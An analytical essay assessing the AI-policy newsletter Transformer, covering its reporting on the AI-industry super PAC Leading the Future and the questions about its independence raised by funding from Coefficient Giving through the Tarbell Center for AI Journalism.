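A super PAC can frighten politicians without changing many votes, so the two articles do not directly contradict each other. But the August article cited Fairshake's win rate as evidence of its power, and the October one was right to discount it. Irwin showed why in Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*, on 6 March 2026. Leading the Future's Republican affiliate had spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, two Texas candidates with Trump's endorsement who won their primaries easily. By backing candidates who were going to win anyway, it could claim victories and warn others. Irwin also criticized the safety side, noting that two candidates backed by Public First had little public record on AI.

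Other outlets mostly described a rising political force that spring. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) made the same comparison with cryptocurrency in February, and The Nation (2026) was still making it in May. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million.

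By 16 October, Hashim judged that the super PAC Leading the Future was in "dire straits". He and Irwin reported in the Weekly Briefing that it had disclosed no new donations for the previous quarter. The investor Ron Conway regretted giving it money, according to a spokesman, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a $25 million donation after staff protested. The super PAC had spent $8.2 million against Bores, who lost the primary, but the winner then called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. They also reported that $200,000 had gone to a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not fit well with the super PAC's original mission.

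Hashim blamed partisan moves that alienated donors, anger among OpenAI's staff, the money safety supporters raised in response and, above all, voters' desire for regulation. Some of this was visible at the start. On the day of Transformer's first article, Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that Conway had been furious with Fairshake a year earlier over a $12 million purchase. Transformer had named Conway as a backer of Leading the Future without mentioning the dispute.

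The October verdict describes the super PAC's fundraising fairly but is less convincing about its finances as a whole. The super PAC and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and still had over $20 million, enough for a large effort in the last weeks. Together, that is only about a third of the $140 million they had announced in April. Hashim did not try to account for the rest, which may include pledges that never arrived, running costs and spending by the non-profit arm. He also wrote that the safety coalition was willing to outspend Leading the Future, but gave no total for the coalition.

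No full tally of how Leading the Future's candidates did in November has turned up, so Hashim's forecast that the group would make no big late moves remains untested. A high win rate would not restore the group's reputation, because most of its recent money had gone to uncompetitive races.

Hashim also wrote that Transformer's reporting had reportedly helped fuel the staff protests that cost the super PAC Brockman's $25 million. If true, this would be the most consequential thing the publication has done, but Hashim has an interest in the claim and it has no independent confirmation.

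In its job notices, Transformer lists eight outlets as having cited it, but these citations are also unconfirmed. The citations that can be traced are more modest. RBC-Ukraine used Hashim's post about o1, and *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a forum post about another election tracker, lists Transformer among the tracker's data sources. Even a citation in a major newspaper would show only that a journalist had noticed Transformer's work.

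## Who pays for Transformer and the dispute over its independence

When Transformer reported the payments to Targeted Victory in January 2026, Nathan Leamer responded by attacking Transformer's funders. It is reasonable to ask about the funding. Subscribers pay nothing and Transformer currently accepts no advertising or sponsorship, so it runs on donations. Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which is also one of the main funders of the AI safety field that Transformer covers.

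### The money

Transformer names Coefficient Giving as its primary funder. The foundation began as a way for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, to give away his fortune. Transformer describes itself as a project of Tarbell, which has other donors. It is unclear whether the foundation sets money aside for Transformer or lets Tarbell decide how to divide it.

The foundation's public grant records reveal only a little about who funds Transformer. *Training for Good*, a page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, records $999,000 awarded in September 2023 to Training for Good, an organisation that Tarbell's founder, Cillian Crosson, had co-founded. The money was for general running costs and the Tarbell Fellowship, which places early-career reporters in newsrooms. Open Philanthropy had earlier listed the same grant at $575,000, so adding the two figures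 would count it twice. The award came eight months before Transformer's public launch, and its stated purpose does not include a newsletter. No tax return from Tarbell has turned up.

Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, last changed in July 2026, lists ten donors besides Coefficient Giving, with dates but no amounts. They include individuals and family foundations, as well as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which have close ties to AI safety or effective altruism. The list omits two Tarbell donors that Transformer has disclosed, Jeff Kaufman and Longview Philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* (2025), Tarbell reported between $100,000 and $1 million each from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival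 and Flourishing Fund.

Tarbell refuses corporate contributions from developers of the most advanced AI, and currently refuses personal donations from their employees. In September 2026 it also returned $28,650 it had raised through the funding site Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That sum is too small to show much about how Tarbell would treat a major donor.

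We found no public source that gives Transformer's own budget. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (2025) asked donors for $6.4 million for five plans, including expanding Transformer, but did not say how much the expansion would cost. Transformer's budget can't be worked out from grants to Tarbell, because Tarbell also spends money on fellowships, residencies and reporting grants.

### Two tests of the disclosure rule

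In the 2024 launch post, Hashim disclosed his past ties and told readers that Open Philanthropy partly funded the programme behind his residency. He wrote that neither Tarbell nor Open Philanthropy had any editorial control, but admitted a potential for bias.

The current standards page has firmer rules and no such admission. Under these rules, funders do not choose stories, review them or influence their conclusions or framing, and Transformer is editorially independent of Tarbell too. The staff promise to disclose the relationship when they report on a funder or interview someone who works for one. They also refuse payment from companies for articles or op-eds.

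Hashim followed the disclosure rule in September 2025, when he wrote in Transformer about Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act. The bill would let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules to experiment with AI, for two years at first and up to ten in total. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute had said the bill would make any AI regulation passed by Congress irrelevant. Hashim thought this was perhaps an overstatement but "directionally correct", and he disclosed in the next sentence that the institute funded Transformer's publisher, though not the size of the donation. He also said the bill had good provisions on risk assessment, and agreed with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, that waivers could help innovators avoid outdated rules.

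In March 2026, Celia Ford's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* was a harder test of Transformer's independence because it was partly about Coefficient Giving, the publication's main funder. Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which Ford put at about $37.8 billion if the company went public at its valuation at the time. That was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had donated in its history. Ford disclosed that the foundation was Transformer's primary funder two paragraphs after first mentioning it. She also disclosed that Kaufman, whose predictions about the donations she reported, had given money to Tarbell.

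The original article named Longview Philanthropy as a likely recipient of Anthropic employees' money without disclosing that Longview had donated to Tarbell. Transformer added the disclosure on 12 March, with a dated note. That was the right way to fix the omission, but it came too late for anyone who had already read the article.

Ford included serious criticism of Coefficient Giving, such as an accusation by Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, that the foundation had refused to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Ford also warned that groupthink could result if Anthropic's employees funded the non-profits that monitor the company, because many staff at those non-profits already shared the employees' worldview. She praised the foundation for admitting that its share of AI safety funding was too large. An editor anxious to please Coefficient Giving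 could easily have cut Elmore's accusation.

The article left attentive readers to work out Transformer's own stake in the subject from Ford's disclosures, when one more sentence would have made it plain. Ford explained that Coefficient Giving now seeks outside donors who can give more than $250,000 a year, and that Anthropic employees might well use it or Longview. In a footnote, she quoted Tarbell's ban on personal donations from such employees, but the quoted policy does not mention money that arrives through a foundation. Transformer could therefore come to depend partly on wealth from a company it covers almost every week.

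The article also touched on another connection, through Tarbell's operations director, Sawyer Bernath. According to Tarbell's 2025 fundraising page, he was on the boards of SecureBio, where Kaufman works, and FAR AI, which Ford named among the non-profits with no published policy on donations from AI company employees. It is not clear whether Bernath was still on either board in March 2026. Even if he was, Transformer's rules did not require it to disclose this, because they cover only funders and reporters' own romantic or financial ties.

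### The dispute over Tarbell's fellowships

In late 2025, Tarbell was publicly criticised for its fellowships, which are separate from Transformer. The dispute started with an October NBC News story about OpenAI's legal threats against non-profits that had criticised the company. Tarbell was paying the reporter through a fellowship, and one of the non-profits in the story was the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor.

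OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, according to the Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). NBC then quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the connection, but Tani did not report any complaint about the story's facts. The company declined to comment to Semafor.

Crosson said Tarbell kept a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work, and that the fellows and their host newsrooms had total autonomy. He called it "telling" that OpenAI had attacked the reporting without addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications and a former executive editor of Time, said the foundation was not involved in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that fellows worked under the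 newsrooms' own editors.

Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, including some stories positive about AI and others critical of Anthropic. But he thought editors might want to hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an outside group with an ideological point of view. Semafor itself had a fellow, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most common subjects. It concluded that many of their angles were popular with AI safety advocates in effective altruism. The review gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, so it can't show that Tarbell's money influenced their coverage. Its examples included cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres,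 which are standard subjects on the AI beat and not particular priorities of effective altruists. It also played down the fellows' positive stories because the same reporters often wrote negative ones, as almost any reporter covering an industry does.

The Examiner had a better point about money. NBC announced major layoffs in October, a month after taking on a fellow whose salary Tarbell paid. The fellowship grew from seven places in 2024 to 16 in 2025. By paying salaries when newsrooms are short of money, Tarbell's donors can increase the amount of AI coverage without requesting any stories.

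### Which criticisms apply to Transformer

Crosson's best defence of the fellowships does not apply to Transformer, which has no host newsroom. A fellow at NBC answers to NBC's editors, who can reject a story and have no duty to raise money for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell called Transformer "our in-house publication" in its appeal to donors and listed Hashim alongside its directors. Its promise not to interfere therefore depends partly on Hashim, who is one of Tarbell's leaders. Transformer's planned departure from Tarbell should solve that problem, but Transformer will depend just as much on Coefficient Giving unless it finds other large donors.

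There is no evidence that funders dictate Transformer's stories. Neither OpenAI's complaint, as Tani reported it, nor the Examiner's review identified a case of a donor doing so, even with the fellows. The denials come from people with an interest in denying it, and outsiders would rarely see a private request. But Ford's use of Elmore's accusation and Hashim's partial disagreement with Kleinman are more likely in a newsroom without such orders. Self-censorship is harder to rule out, since an editor with one main funder can tell without instructions which stories might cost the newsroom funding.

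The claim that donors influence coverage by choosing whom to fund is much stronger. Open Philanthropy made its 2023 grant as part of its work to grow the community of people focused on global catastrophic risks. In an early appeal, the Tarbell Fellowship promised a discussion space for "impact-focused journalists". In 2025, Tarbell told donors that newsrooms would neglect AI partly because journalists were sceptical about transformative AI and its dangers.

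A Tarbell employee, evidently Bernath, gave the frankest account in *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name sawyer (2025). He wrote that Tarbell is not an advocacy organisation and often funds reporting it disagrees with, partly because it is probably wrong about some things. He also said that editors want ordinary AI stories far more than stories about human extinction. If Tarbell tried to fill newsrooms with journalists worried about extinction, he wrote, people would accuse it of manipulating journalism, "and they'd be right!", and the scandal would damage the wider effort to reduce the risk. Crosson had asked him to write up his personal views but did not review the post. His account suggests that Tarbell's support for varied reporting is sincere, but also that concern for AI safety helps to explain it.

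Donors had an even clearer idea of what they would get from Transformer than from a class of fellows, because Hashim had built it around transformative AI and published his opinions. He was already sending his private email before his residency, so his outlook did not come from Tarbell's money. Without that money, though, there would probably be far less of this coverage.

Tarbell's 2025 appeal named the super PAC Leading the Future as an example of industry influence that investigations could expose, and Transformer went on to investigate the group for more than a year. This is weak evidence that Tarbell influenced the coverage, because Transformer had published its first article on the group about three weeks before Tarbell last updated the appeal, and Tarbell could just as easily have got the example from Hashim.

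Other donors choose journalism projects in the same way. The Ford Foundation gave the Pulitzer Center, another journalism non-profit, $525,000 to help train 1,000 journalists to cover AI. Its stated aim was to refocus policy debate on "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios", nearly the opposite of Tarbell's emphasis. Transformer's funding is therefore fairly normal for non-profit journalism, but a congressional aide who reads only Transformer still gets a selection of news that one group of donors chose to support.

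The complaint that readers are not told about funding was fair when NBC's story first appeared, but it is mostly wrong about Transformer. Hashim disclosed Open Philanthropy's money on the first day, and the standards page names the main funder and links to Tarbell's other donors. The biggest gap in disclosure concerns the people Transformer quotes. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it provides a large share of AI safety philanthropy, so many of the field's experts probably depend on the same foundation as the reporters interviewing them, and the rule does not require Transformer to mention this.

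This overlap seems to be common. Open Philanthropy's *In the News*, a list of coverage of the foundation's work and its grantees, includes a March 2025 Transformer article on defences against AI risks. Sources can also help fund Tarbell. Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo Research, which ran the o1 tests, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell on Manifund. He praised its journalists for accurate articles and critical questions, and said he did not mean that they shared his opinions. Disclosing every shared funder would clutter the Weekly Briefing, but each edition could end with a standing note that Transformer's main funder also supports many of the organisations the newsletter covers.
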